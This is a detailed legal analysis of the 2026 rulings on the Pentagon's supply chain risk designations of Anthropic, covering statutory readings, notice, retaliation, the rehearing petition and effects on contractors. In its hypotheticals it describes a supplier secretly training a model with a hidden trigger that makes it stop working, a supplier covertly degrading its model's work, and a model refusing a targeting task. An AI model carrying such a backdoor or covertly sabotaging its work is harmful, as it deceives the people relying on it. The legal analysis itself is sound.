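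"Dispute" is too strong a word, since the California record did not show what the executive had asked, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Still, the question alone might have made the Pentagon uncertain, and under the majority's deferential approach the government had to show little more than reasonable uncertainty.

Anthropic's main technical defense was that it could not interfere with a model the Pentagon was already running. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The Pentagon can refuse a new version, but then it has to keep using an old one while its opponents' systems improve.

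This answer is stronger against an open restriction than against a hidden one. Testing protects the Pentagon from a secret fault only if the testers find it, but they would find an announced refusal immediately. Even then, the Pentagon would not have the model it wants, and would have to accept the refusal, keep the old version or buy from somebody else. That is an ordinary problem for a buyer, and the Pentagon could have switched suppliers without a designation.

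### Less intrusive measures

Hegseth also had to determine that less intrusive measures were "not reasonably available." Anthropic's lawyer had told the judges in May that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude.

The majority replied that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" over a detailed inquiry into every possible use of Claude by each of the Pentagon's prime contractors, which would have involved "delay, expense, and uncertainty." The majority identified a weakness in Anthropic's argument, because the Pentagon would still have received Claude inside other companies' products.

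The Pentagon had options between a complete exclusion and a contractor-by-contractor investigation. It could have told every prime contractor not to use Claude for targeting, for example, or to have a second model ready for any system used in combat. It could also have limited the exclusion to intelligence and weapons systems and left office software alone. It could have done any of these without first examining every use. These measures would have left some risk, and Hegseth could reasonably have rejected them for that reason. But the statute requires him to determine that such measures are not reasonably available, not just that he prefers a simpler one.

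The majority's approach also makes the requirement easiest to satisfy for the most widely used products, where a total exclusion does the most damage. The more contractors use a supplier's software, the more work a detailed inquiry takes, and the more easily an agency can justify a total exclusion.

### Notice after the decision

Anthropic argued that Hegseth had no urgent reason to skip the 30 days' notice that Section 4713 normally requires.

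Bot Mutiny reports that the majority held any error to be harmless. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic a supplemental notice with supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to change his mind. Because the company had "already mounted a failed challenge," it "can no longer show prejudice" from the lack of an earlier one.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, says the court held that the immediate exclusion "on urgent, national security grounds" was lawful. That is the practical result, but if an error would have been harmless, the court did not need to decide whether the situation was urgent, so the ruling gives agencies little guidance on when they may skip notice.

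Courts often disregard procedural errors that did not affect the outcome, which makes sense because repeating the process would do little good. If the judges had sent this case back for a hearing, Hegseth would have reconsidered the same arguments he had rejected in June.

But the same reasoning could excuse almost any agency that skips notice. The agency could exclude the supplier first, then ask for its response and reject it, and the supplier would have had its chance to respond by the time a court decided the case. Congress gave suppliers 30 days to respond *before* an ordinary exclusion, when the official has not yet publicly committed to a position. Hegseth had announced his decision on February 27 and called it "final," so a response in the spring was less likely to change it than one made before the announcement.

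The D.C. Circuit had taken a stricter view five weeks earlier in the case of Hesai, the Chinese lidar maker, when it refused to assume that a chance to respond would have made no difference. The next day, August 19, Anthropic sent the judges a new legal authority, most likely the *Hesai* opinion, and the government replied a week later. The two rulings can be reconciled because Hesai had never been able to answer the new evidence against it, while Anthropic had answered and lost. Together, though, they favor an agency that holds a late hearing over one that holds none.

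The majority rejected the constitutional claim on similar grounds. Due process sometimes allows the government to act first and hear objections later, and the majority held that the need to move quickly justified doing so in Anthropic's case. In its view, the Pentagon "promptly notified the company of the exclusion and its supporting rationale" and then gave Anthropic a fair chance to contest both.

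The dates only partly support that description. Anthropic learned of the exclusion promptly, a day after Hegseth signed the determination, but it waited another 15 days for the reasons and about eleven more weeks for Hegseth's final answer. The original decision could still have been urgent, because an agency can act quickly to contain a danger and then take its time over an appeal. But Anthropic was excluded from the Pentagon's business while it waited, so the delay hurt the company far more than it hurt the government.

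### A refused contract term or criticism

The majority accepted two of the three parts of Anthropic's free speech claim. It agreed that the First Amendment protects the company's advocacy on AI safety and that excluding Claude was plainly serious enough to count as retaliation. The claim failed on the third part because the majority saw "no causal connection" between the advocacy and the exclusion, according to an extract of the opinion published by the magazine Reason.

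Katsas concluded from the order of events that "the nub of this dispute was contractual." Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon did not punish it in 2024 or 2025 and gave it a share of a $200 million contract program. After Amodei published his January 2026 essay calling for limits on AI weapons, the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term in February.

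Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an executive action is lawful. Hegseth had complained of "virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology," but he had also called Anthropic's conduct a textbook case of how not to do business with the Pentagon and demanded full access to its models.

The timeline is persuasive evidence that Anthropic's general views on AI were not the reason for the exclusion, because the Pentagon would probably have acted sooner if they had been. The private meeting of February 24 also supports the majority, because Hegseth threatened there to designate Anthropic if it refused the term, whether or not it refused publicly.

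The timeline is less informative about Anthropic's criticism during the negotiations, because that criticism grew in the same weeks as the contract dispute and the order of events can't separate their effects. The majority's conclusion may still be right, but "no causal connection" is a strong description of a decision whose main supporting analysis, Michael's memorandum, includes complaints about the company's behavior in the press.

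The speech ruling also fits awkwardly with the majority's reading of the statute. Under the speech ruling, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing to sign a contract term, but the risk the majority identified under the statute was that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which it would have continued to do after signing. The two can be reconciled if a supplier that accepts all lawful uses also gives up the right to train its model to refuse them, because the Pentagon could then sue or withhold payment if the supplier did so anyway. But this makes the contract the real protection against the risk, and the Pentagon could have obtained that protection by buying only from companies willing to sign.

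### Henderson's dissent

Henderson reached the opposite conclusion from the same definition. She thought "manipulate" refers to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means," based on the words around it, especially "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function." The law's history supported her, because Congress had created the power to deal with "nefarious actors." She concluded that the power did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

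She objected most strongly to the consequences of what she called the secretary's "sterilized definition." Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating a covered article." Any company that replaced Anthropic would then have to give Hegseth what he wanted or "risk being designated a national security threat."

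Clearinghouse's summary appears to misstate Henderson's position, probably by omitting the word "not." According to the summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk, which would have been a reason to join the majority. But CCIA, Reason and ABC News all report that she thought the law did not authorize the exclusion.

Her prediction about other suppliers is hard to dismiss. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and each could add refusals to a new version. OpenAI had published its own limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons when it took over some of Anthropic's work. The majority's reading of the definition also covers OpenAI, which designs its product to decline some requests, so only the contract negotiations can explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and hired OpenAI.

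The majority could answer that the definition is only the first test, since the Pentagon must also find that the risk is significant and that it needs an exclusion to address it. A word processor that refuses to open a damaged file would meet the broad definition but fail those other tests. These limits are real, but they depend on judgments about national security, and the majority deferred heavily to Hegseth on those judgments. When Anthropic petitioned the full court in October to rehear the case, it called the resulting power "virtually unchecked," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

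### "Any person" and "maliciously"

The majority had a good textual reason to resist Anthropic's account of the law. When Congress wrote Section 4713, it had the text of Section 3252 available, and it chose "any person" over "an adversary" and "manipulate" over "subvert." Requiring hostility under both laws would ignore at least some of that difference.

But "any person" describes who might act, not what they might do. The phrase ensures that the law covers a disgruntled American programmer who plants a fault in a payroll system. He is not an adversary in the military sense, but he is still a saboteur. The phrase defeats the argument that an American company can never be a supply chain risk, but it does not show that an honest company is one.

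The dissent relies on a familiar rule that courts read a general word in light of its neighbors. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered whether a fisherman who had thrown undersized grouper overboard violated a law against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. The controlling opinion held that "tangible object," next to "record" and "document," meant an object used to store information, so it did not cover fish. Courts do not always apply the rule. In *Ali v. Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2008), the Court read "any other law enforcement officer" to mean all law enforcement officers, although the words just before it mentioned only customs and excise officers.

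The list of verbs in Section 4713 supports arguments on both sides. "Maliciously" modifies only one of the four verbs, and "extract data" has no motive attached, which suggests that Congress required malice only where it wanted to. On the other hand, a backup service routinely extracts data with its customer's permission, and nobody would call that a supply chain risk. Readers naturally assume that the law means data taken without permission, because the neighboring words affect how they understand "extract data".

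The biggest problem for the majority's reading is the word "maliciously." Suppose an honest software maker adds an automatic restart that its customer does not want, and the restart interrupts the customer's work. The maker has introduced an unwanted function, but not maliciously, so that part of the definition does not apply. On the majority's reading, the definition still applies, because the maker has skillfully arranged the product's design so as to disrupt its use. That would make "maliciously" redundant, and courts try to avoid readings that make a word redundant. Henderson's reading does not have this problem.

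The dictionary sense is also very broad, even apart from motive. If to manipulate is to "operate," then an employee who opens a spreadsheet manipulates it. The majority needs a narrower idea of manipulation to make the definition useful, and the obvious place to find one is in the surrounding verbs.

The two readings agree about many cases and differ mainly about open restrictions. The table applies them to five examples.

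| Example | Majority's reading | Dissent's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign agent hides a fault in an update | Covered | Covered |
| A supplier secretly weakens its product's work on tasks it disapproves of | Covered | Covered |
| A supplier openly trains its model to refuse a task | Covered | Not covered |
| A contract forbids a use, but the product would still perform it | Doubtful unless the supplier could also change the product | Not covered |
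| A careless programming error crashes the product | Probably not covered, since nobody arranged it | Not covered |

The second example matters to the government's argument about hidden changes to Claude. Under Henderson's reading, the Pentagon could still exclude a supplier that might secretly degrade its product for reasons the supplier considered moral. But the Pentagon would need evidence of that risk beyond the supplier's open refusals.

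The legislative history favors the dissent, with some limits. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words show which threats it had in mind. The Senate committee's report on the bill supports that criticism, since all of its examples involve fears of covert access. Frazier accepts that such material does not settle a case. The Supreme Court said in *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998) that laws often reach beyond the problem that prompted them. Because "manipulate" is unclear, the committee's report can help a court choose between two plausible meanings, but it would be a weaker basis for overriding a clear one.

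### A failure announced in advance

The majority's concern makes most sense from a commander's point of view. Suppose a ship's crew uses an AI model to sort radar contacts, and the model refuses to classify an approaching object because doing so might lead to an automatic strike. The crew has seconds to respond, and it makes no difference to them whether a foreign spy or a well-meaning engineer caused the refusal. It might be sensible for a law meant to protect military systems to apply based on what a supplier's product does, regardless of the supplier's reasons.

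Secrecy still matters because it determines what the Pentagon can do beforehand. The navy can test for a limit that the supplier has disclosed and install a different model for that job, but if somebody has hidden a fault, the crew finds out during the attack. Ordinary purchasing decisions protect the Pentagon well from disclosed limits and badly from hidden faults, which is a good reason for Congress to have created a special power for hidden faults.

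The distinction is less clear for AI than for radar hardware. Anthropic can disclose the principles it trains into Claude, but it cannot list every request the model will refuse. An unexpected refusal is not deceptive, but it can surprise a crew as badly as a deceptive one. The majority was right that this is a military risk, but the risk can justify the designation only if "manipulate" covers the unpredictable results of honest training, which occur in every large language model the Pentagon might buy.

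## October to December 2026: whether both rulings can be right

The rulings that one designation was lawful and the other was not can both be right, even though Hegseth signed both designations on March 3 and based them on the same four-page memorandum. Emil Michael wrote the risk assessment himself, which broke a Pentagon rule that applies only to Section 3252. That mistake could invalidate the Section 3252 designation and leave the other standing.

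The reasoning in the two rulings is much harder to reconcile. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed with the D.C. Circuit majority on several questions that do not depend on which statute the Pentagon used. Her permanent injunction depends partly on her answers to them.

| Issue | August ruling (Section 3252) | September majority (Section 4713) | Does the wording explain the difference? |
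|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain risk | Covert acts or hacks | Manipulating a product so as to deny a function, whatever the motive | Partly |
| Evidence | No sign that Anthropic would sabotage Claude | Real doubt that Claude would do what the military needed | Partly, because the courts looked for different risks |
| Deference | Cannot replace a concrete reason to expect sabotage | Covers predictions and the balance of risks | Only through the definition |
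| Less intrusive measures | Hegseth stated the conclusion without analysis | Hegseth could choose a clean break | No |
| Speech | Criticism was a substantial motive | The refused contract term was the cause | No |
| Notice | Required beforehand, since nothing was urgent | A later hearing was enough, since the Pentagon had to move quickly | No |

### The supplier's motive

A court could reasonably require a hostile motive under Section 3252 but not under Section 4713. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, while Section 4713 concerns "any person" who may "manipulate" a product.

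However, Lin relied on the list of verbs as well as the word "adversary." She read the list as a whole and concluded that it was about covert acts. Both that list and the one in Section 4713 begin with sabotage and malicious functions, but the D.C. Circuit majority decided that these opening words did not affect the meaning of the last verb.

The courts' methods seem to matter more than the difference in the statutes' wording. If Lin had applied her method to Section 4713, she would probably have ended up close to Judge Henderson's dissent. If the majority had applied dictionary definitions to Section 3252, it could have found that an adversary is an opponent and that to subvert is to undermine. Anthropic was the Pentagon's opponent in a negotiation, and a model that declines a task arguably undermines the system it belongs to. That reading is more strained than the majority's reading of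 "manipulate," but it is possible.

The definition also affects how much evidence the government needs. Both courts accepted that judges should respect the Pentagon's predictions about security. Lin wanted a reason to expect a secret act, and the majority wanted a reason to expect that Claude might not perform. A judge could consistently accept the prediction that Claude might not perform and reject the prediction of a secret act.

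The two laws use the same words for the requirement about less intrusive measures, so the wording cannot explain why the rulings disagree about it. Lin looked for signs that Hegseth had weighed alternatives, while the majority asked whether a complete exclusion was a reasonable choice. Under both laws, the official must actually make the determination, and it must be defensible.

### The government's motive

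The same First Amendment applies in San Francisco and Washington, and both courts considered the same few weeks of events, but there is still some room for different answers. Lin reviewed three measures together, and two of them, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, contained open insults. The D.C. Circuit could review only the Section 4713 exclusion.

The two courts also reached different stages of the test. Lin found that Anthropic's criticism was a substantial motive, so the government had to prove it would have done the same thing anyway. The majority found no causal connection and therefore didn't require that proof. The burden of proof can decide a case in which officials had mixed motives.

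But Lin also considered the designation by itself, and found that the references to Anthropic's public stance in Michael's memorandum were "direct evidence" that the company's speech had motivated the government. The same memorandum was the main support for the Section 4713 designation. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day and gave the same reasons for each. He can hardly have signed one partly to punish criticism and the other solely because of a contract term, so at least one court is wrong about his motives.

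The February 24 ultimatum supports the majority's account and the memorandum supports Lin's, which suggests a mixed motive. In that case, the government should have had to prove that it would have designated a company that refused the same term quietly. It may be able to prove this, but the D.C. Circuit did not require it to.

### Urgency and notice

The rulings on notice are the opposite of what the wording of the statutes would suggest. Anthropic won on notice under Section 3252, which does not require it, and lost under Section 4713, which normally does.

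This happened because Lin applied the Constitution, which protects Anthropic equally under both laws. She relied heavily on the D.C. Circuit's own precedents, including *Hesai* and the earlier cases about alleged terrorist groups, and saw "no principled basis" for treating a Section 3252 designation differently.

The two courts could both be right about urgency if they were worried about different dangers. Lin was considering a secret fault in a future version of Claude. The Pentagon decides when to install a new version, so it could wait. The majority was also worried that Claude might refuse a task during a war that was already under way, which could happen any day.

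The exclusion did little to reduce that danger, since Claude stayed on Pentagon networks during the phase-out. So the majority's view of urgency is hard to defend even if the majority was right about the risk.

The judges also disagreed about the value of a hearing. In their April order, reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy, the three D.C. Circuit judges wrote that an earlier hearing would matter to Anthropic only as a way to keep profitable contracts. Lin thought a hearing might have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about how Claude works. A hearing can do both, and correcting a mistake would help the Pentagon too.

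Lin also relied on a D.C. Circuit decision about harmless error, *Sprint v. FCC* (2003), which held that an agency's "utter failure to comply" with required procedures is not harmless if there is "any uncertainty at all" about its effect. The majority could answer that Anthropic eventually got to make its case and did not change Hegseth's mind. Whether that removes all uncertainty depends on how willing he was by June to reconsider.

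### Three suppliers

Suppose three companies each offer the Navy a model that analyzes drone video. The Navy would run the model on a classified network that the companies cannot access, and it also wants the model to choose strike targets without human approval.

Alder has secretly trained its model to stop working whenever a particular symbol appears in the video. Birch has publicly announced that its model will not choose targets, and has trained it to refuse. Cedar's model will choose targets if asked, but the licence forbids the Navy to ask. Cedar cannot change the installed model or find out whether the Navy is obeying the licence.

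| Supplier | Lin's reading of Section 3252 | Majority's reading of Section 4713 | Henderson's reading of Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder: hidden switch | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Birch: open refusals | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Cedar: limits only in the contract | Not covered | Covered only if it might build the limits into a new version | Not covered |

Alder's switch is sabotage on any reading, and Lin's reading would cover it even if Alder were American. The Pentagon would also have a good reason to act without warning, because a warning might lead Alder to tell somebody about the symbol or hide the evidence.

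The judges disagree about Birch. The majority's reading could cover Birch because it designed its model to decline a function, but the Pentagon would still have to find that the risk was significant and that no milder measure was reasonably available. If the Navy needed the model only to label ships, the refusal to choose targets would hardly matter. Lin and Henderson would not apply either law to an open refusal, but the Navy could still reject Birch's bid because the model does not do the whole job.

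A later presidential memo suggests a milder measure for suppliers like Birch. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the memo, issued in June, requires AI vendors to get the government's approval before they switch off, weaken or change a model that troops rely on. A saboteur would ignore such a rule, but an honest company would probably follow it and not add new refusals without permission. The memo did not exist in March, so Hegseth can't be faulted for not relying on it, though he could have proposed a similar contract term.

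Cedar is the hardest case for the majority. A licence does not "arrange, operate, or control" anything inside the model, so it should not be enough under the majority's own definition. The government could argue that Cedar might enforce its licence by training the next version to refuse. But the government would need some reason to expect this, because otherwise the law would cover every company that releases new versions.

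Nothing in the record shows that Anthropic is like Alder. Anthropic's two disputed limits existed only in the contract, like Cedar's. But Anthropic also trains general values into Claude, which makes it partly like Birch. Both courts knew about the training and the contract limits, but the majority gave more weight to the training and Lin gave more to the contract.

Under the majority's reading, whether the definition covers Anthropic depends on how Claude Gov, the version the Pentagon used, responds to the disputed tasks. If its training makes it refuse to select a target or search through Americans' messages, Anthropic is in Birch's position and the definition covers it. If Claude Gov would do these things when asked, Anthropic is closer to Cedar, and the majority needed a better reason to expect the next version to be different.

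There is not much evidence either way. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of Anthropic's public sector business, said that outside the contract talks, government customers had given only positive feedback about Claude's performance. The government did not contradict him. But the contract may have kept customers from trying the tasks it forbade. The Pentagon had its own copies of the model and could have answered much of the question by testing them. Under Lin's reading the answer makes no difference, because neither Birch nor Cedar is a supply chain risk.

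### The rehearing petition

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or en banc, before all the court's active judges. The federal appeals rules discourage en banc rehearings, and a party seeking one ordinarily has to show a conflict with a Supreme Court or appeals court decision, or a question of exceptional importance.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic claims both and also points to the conflict with Lin's ruling. That conflict is not enough by itself, because only conflicts with higher courts count under the rules, but it helps show that the case is important.

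In one of the petition's four arguments, Anthropic says the majority's reading of the definition gives the secretary "and others" almost unlimited power over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes this as a warning that the government could punish American companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

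The heads of all other federal agencies have the same power to exclude suppliers under Section 4713. Only the D.C. Circuit hears challenges to these exclusions, so no other appeals court can read the law differently and create the kind of split that often prompts the Supreme Court to step in. This is a good reason for the full D.C. Circuit to review the majority's reading now.

On the statutory notice requirement, Anthropic argues that Hegseth invoked urgency in "a single conclusory sentence" and that the majority should not have excused the error as harmless. *Sprint* helps Anthropic, but it must still explain what it would have said in March that it did not say in the spring.

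The due process argument probably fits the en banc standard best, because Anthropic alleges that the ruling conflicts with the D.C. Circuit's own decisions. Anthropic says the ruling gives an American company "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations." The majority could answer that those decisions let the government act first when it shows a specific need.

Winning on due process alone might not help Anthropic much, because the court could do as it did in *Hesai* and leave the designation in place while the Pentagon corrected the procedure.

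On speech, Anthropic argues that the majority found no retaliatory intent despite Hegseth's public attacks on the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "ideology." It contrasts this with Lin's finding of direct evidence of retaliation. The issue matters to every company that criticizes a government customer. But this may be the hardest argument to get reheard, because it depends on what a few officials were thinking during one dispute, and full courts generally prefer to settle questions of law.

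### The case for and against a rehearing

Two articles in the legal publication Lawfare support Anthropic in different ways. In one, Frazier thinks the majority should have paid more attention to what Congress said about the threats it had in mind. He acknowledges that some observers have predicted that courts will stop using this kind of evidence, but notes that Supreme Court justices of different outlooks have recently been willing to look beyond the text of a law.

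The weakness of his case is that the Senate committee, in its report on the bill, did not discuss a supplier that openly restricts its product. The committee may have thought ordinary contracting could deal with such a supplier, or the question may never have come up. Judges who think the meaning of "manipulate" is clear will not consult the report.

Morse counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had sided with the executive branch, so he expects it to rehear Anthropic's case. In 2020, the full court overturned two panel rulings that had favored the executive branch. One had ordered a trial judge to dismiss the prosecution of Michael Flynn, a former national security adviser, and the other had stopped a House committee from enforcing a subpoena against Don McGahn, a former White House counsel.

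Henderson sided with the executive in both of those panel rulings, so her dissent for Anthropic may carry extra weight with her colleagues. A rehearing needs a majority vote of the active judges, and Democratic presidents appointed most of them. President Trump appointed both judges in the September majority, as Bloomberg noted.

Three cases are still a small sample, and the court stepped in in all of them. A fair count would also include the rulings for the executive that it let stand. The D.C. Circuit rehears very few cases en banc, and some of its judges may be reluctant to second-guess a military purchasing decision even if they dislike the majority's reading.

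A victory before the full court might not last, either. In April 2025 the full court overturned a panel order that had let the president remove two officials from independent agencies, but about six weeks later the Supreme Court let the removals take effect while the case continued. A rehearing seems quite possible, but Morse is somewhat too confident in calling it "likely".

Few commentators seem to have defended the majority in print. Eastman (2026) did so in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, on the conservative legal blog Legal Insurrection. Eastman says the court accepted Hegseth's central point that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. That point is correct, and Lin and Anthropic agree with it. It justifies buying from somebody else, but the hard question is whether it also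 justifies a formal finding that the supplier is a security risk.

Bot Mutiny reported that the Pentagon told CNBC it does not comment on pending litigation. Its silence in court would not mean much either, because the appeals rules let the other side answer a rehearing petition only if the court asks it to. The court ordinarily asks before it grants a petition, so a request for a response would be the first sign that the judges were interested. As of early December, there seems to be no public report of a request, an order on the petition or a settlement.

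### Which designation is in force

The Section 4713 designation is in force and the Section 3252 designation is not. Lin issued her final order separately from her August opinion. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the order permanently blocks the measures Anthropic challenged in California but leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. The order does not affect the Section 4713 designation.

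The Pentagon may therefore refuse to buy from Anthropic, and may keep it out of subcontracts, in any procurement that Section 4713 covers. Those procurements include ordinary office software as well as national security systems, so the California ruling changes little about Anthropic's direct business with the Pentagon. The ruling matters more outside the Pentagon, where the president's order no longer stops other agencies from buying Claude and Hegseth's ban no longer threatens contractors that use it in unrelated work.

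In early September Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk for both the Pentagon and the defense industry, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He was right about the Pentagon, but his statement about the industry was too broad, because the designation applies to defense companies only in their work on covered Pentagon procurements.

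Even if the D.C. Circuit agrees to rehear the case, the designation will not lapse automatically. The court refused to suspend it in April, so Anthropic would have to ask again or wait for a final decision. By then the Pentagon may have finished removing Claude. Constantin reported that the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models, and expected the rest to follow by the end of that month. Winning then would mainly remove the label and restore Anthropic's right to compete for future contracts.

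The Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal from Lin's March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Public reports do not show whether that appeal has resumed, or whether the government has appealed the August judgment. If the Ninth Circuit upheld Lin's findings on speech or due process, two appeals courts would disagree about what the Constitution required in the same dispute, and the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take the case. If the D.C. Circuit refuses a rehearing, Anthropic will have 90 days to ask the Supreme Court for review.

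## What the designations changed for contractors and other AI suppliers

### Customers and revenue

In early March, before any court had ruled, McNamee reported for the news site Capital Brief that defense technology firms were abandoning Claude. According to undisputed evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about dealing with the company, and investors raised similar concerns.

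The court described one partner that had paid Anthropic several million dollars a year and switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. That agency is not part of the Pentagon, so neither designation applied to the work. The partner was presumably reacting to the president's order or to the general alarm.

Anthropic forecast much larger losses if all the measures took full effect. It expected to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars." But Judge Lin blocked two of those measures, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, starting April 2. The next day the General Services Administration restored Anthropic's models to its chat tool and its list of approved suppliers, according to Wiley's *Developments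 in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing. Lin discounted growth that came after her injunction, which is fair for the measures she had blocked. But the Section 4713 designation was in force the whole time, so the growth suggests that this designation alone did not cripple the company. The growth is weak evidence about Anthropic's defense business, because fast-growing commercial sales could raise total revenue even if the company lost every military customer.

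In April the D.C. Circuit called the financial risk to Anthropic "relatively contained." That seems right for the designation the court was reviewing, though Anthropic's losses do not appear to have been made public.

### What a defense contractor had to do

A Section 4713 determination keeps Anthropic out of subcontracts, but most of a contractor's other duties must come from its own contract. In its March removal memorandum, the Pentagon told contracting officers to notify contractors within 30 days and gave contractors 180 days to confirm compliance in writing. Four technology trade associations said in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, that in their members' experience the Pentagon wanted contractors to start complying within days or weeks, while its own offices had the full 180 days.

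Section 4713 reaches contractors mainly through a standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's advisory *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. The clause forbids contractors to use a banned supplier's products "as part of the performance" of a contract, even if they never deliver those products to the government. A contractor must make a reasonable inquiry into its use of them, report anything it finds to the contracting officer within three business days, and submit a plan for dealing with it within ten. It must also include the same terms in its subcontracts.

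It is doubtful whether this clause applies to Anthropic. Its text refers to FASCSA orders, which go through a separate procedure, and the government is not publicly known to have issued one against Anthropic. A&O Shearman and TechNet both treat the clause as applying anyway. The associations also complained that the Pentagon was using its Section 4713 determination as if it were a FASCSA order, without the steps Congress requires for one. A contractor could raise this objection in a dispute, but few would want a dispute with their biggest customer.

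Finding where a contractor has used Claude can be difficult. Contractors use it to write code, automate office work, test the security of their products and look for vulnerabilities. A company can easily find a paid subscription or a product feature that sends requests to Claude, but it often can't tell which lines of an existing program Claude helped to write.

Suppose a company sells warehouse software to the Navy and a slightly different version to shipping firms. The Navy version includes a help assistant that runs on Claude. The company's engineers write both versions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and its HR department uses Claude to draft job postings.

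The help assistant has to be removed, but the personnel office can keep using Claude. It is less clear whether the programming tool is allowed. The government conceded that contractors could use Claude under a general licence, but that concession concerned Section 3252. A&O Shearman warned that an aggressive reading of "as part of the performance" could forbid the same use under Section 4713.

Shared code is harder still, because if the engineers use Claude on the shipping version and later copy part of it into the Navy version, it is unclear whether they have used Claude to perform the Navy contract. The company could split its engineers into two teams with separate code, but it may be cheaper to give up Claude altogether. Its lawyers will probably prefer that too, because the company has to sign a statement that it has complied, and a knowingly false statement can lead to liability under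 the False Claims Act. A ban that legally covers only Pentagon work can therefore lead a company to stop using Claude in its private business as well.

The standard clause lets a contractor ask for a waiver, but the March memorandum "prohibits waivers." The only exception is a temporary exemption, which the Pentagon's chief information officer can grant in "rare and extraordinary circumstances." The contractor's Pentagon customer has to request the exemption and provide a plan for managing the risk and proof that no alternative exists.

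The associations gave no total cost in dollars. They wrote that some members would need at least six months to replace Claude at the same level of security, and that many had found no good substitute for some tasks. The associations supported Anthropic, so they had a reason to stress the burden, but six months is plausible because the Pentagon itself took about seven months to stop using Claude.

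### Duties that came only from social media

Some of the associations' questions were about Hegseth's post, which barred contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. They asked whether a cloud company that sells to the military would have to stop hosting Claude for customers with no connection to the government, and whether the ban covered code Claude had already written for contractors' commercial products.

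The designation in force requires neither. By the time the associations filed their brief on April 22, the California court had blocked Hegseth's ban, and the government had confirmed that the Pentagon would not terminate contractors for using Anthropic in other work. TechNet was right that Hegseth's post had caused confusion, but it overstated how much of the confusion remained.

| Demand | Source | Status in early December 2026 |
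|---|---|---|
| Keep Anthropic out of subcontracts in covered Pentagon procurements | Section 4713 determination | In force |
| Search for Claude in contract work, report it and plan its removal | FAR 52.204-30 | Binding if the contract contains the clause and the clause applies |
| Confirm removal in writing | March removal memorandum | Binding once it is in the contract |
| Keep Anthropic out of subcontracts for national security systems | Section 3252 designation | Blocked, but Section 4713 covers much of the same ground |
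| Drop Claude from work for civilian agencies | President's post, through the agencies | Blocked |
| End all business with Anthropic | Hegseth's post | Blocked; the government concedes it had no statutory basis |

### The Pentagon's agreements with other AI companies

The companies that replaced Anthropic help show whether the Pentagon could have got what it needed through ordinary bargaining. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* reports that in early March, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were available on the Pentagon's unclassified systems and talks about classified systems were under way.

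On August 31 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, to GenAI.mil, which already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The dispute with Anthropic had begun over this platform.

The Pentagon's full contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI do not seem to be public, so their exact terms are unclear. If officials followed Hegseth's January order to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, all three companies accepted some version of the clause.

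OpenAI's agreement suggests that a supplier could accept the clause and still announce limits. If its bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons only restated existing law and Pentagon policy, as Endrias and Rozenshtein suspected, they did not conflict with the clause. Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even to lawful uses. The Pentagon seems to have been unwilling to accept such limits from any supplier.

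Bargaining appears to have worked for the Pentagon's direct purchases. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on February 28, three days before Hegseth signed either designation. The Pentagon could have bought a replacement model without the designations.

The designations may also have helped the Pentagon by making some other suppliers, who saw what happened to Anthropic, less willing to hold out for their own terms. There is no public evidence that this happened. If it did, the Pentagon gained a bargaining advantage from laws that Congress wrote to deal with sabotage, which is what the trade associations fear.

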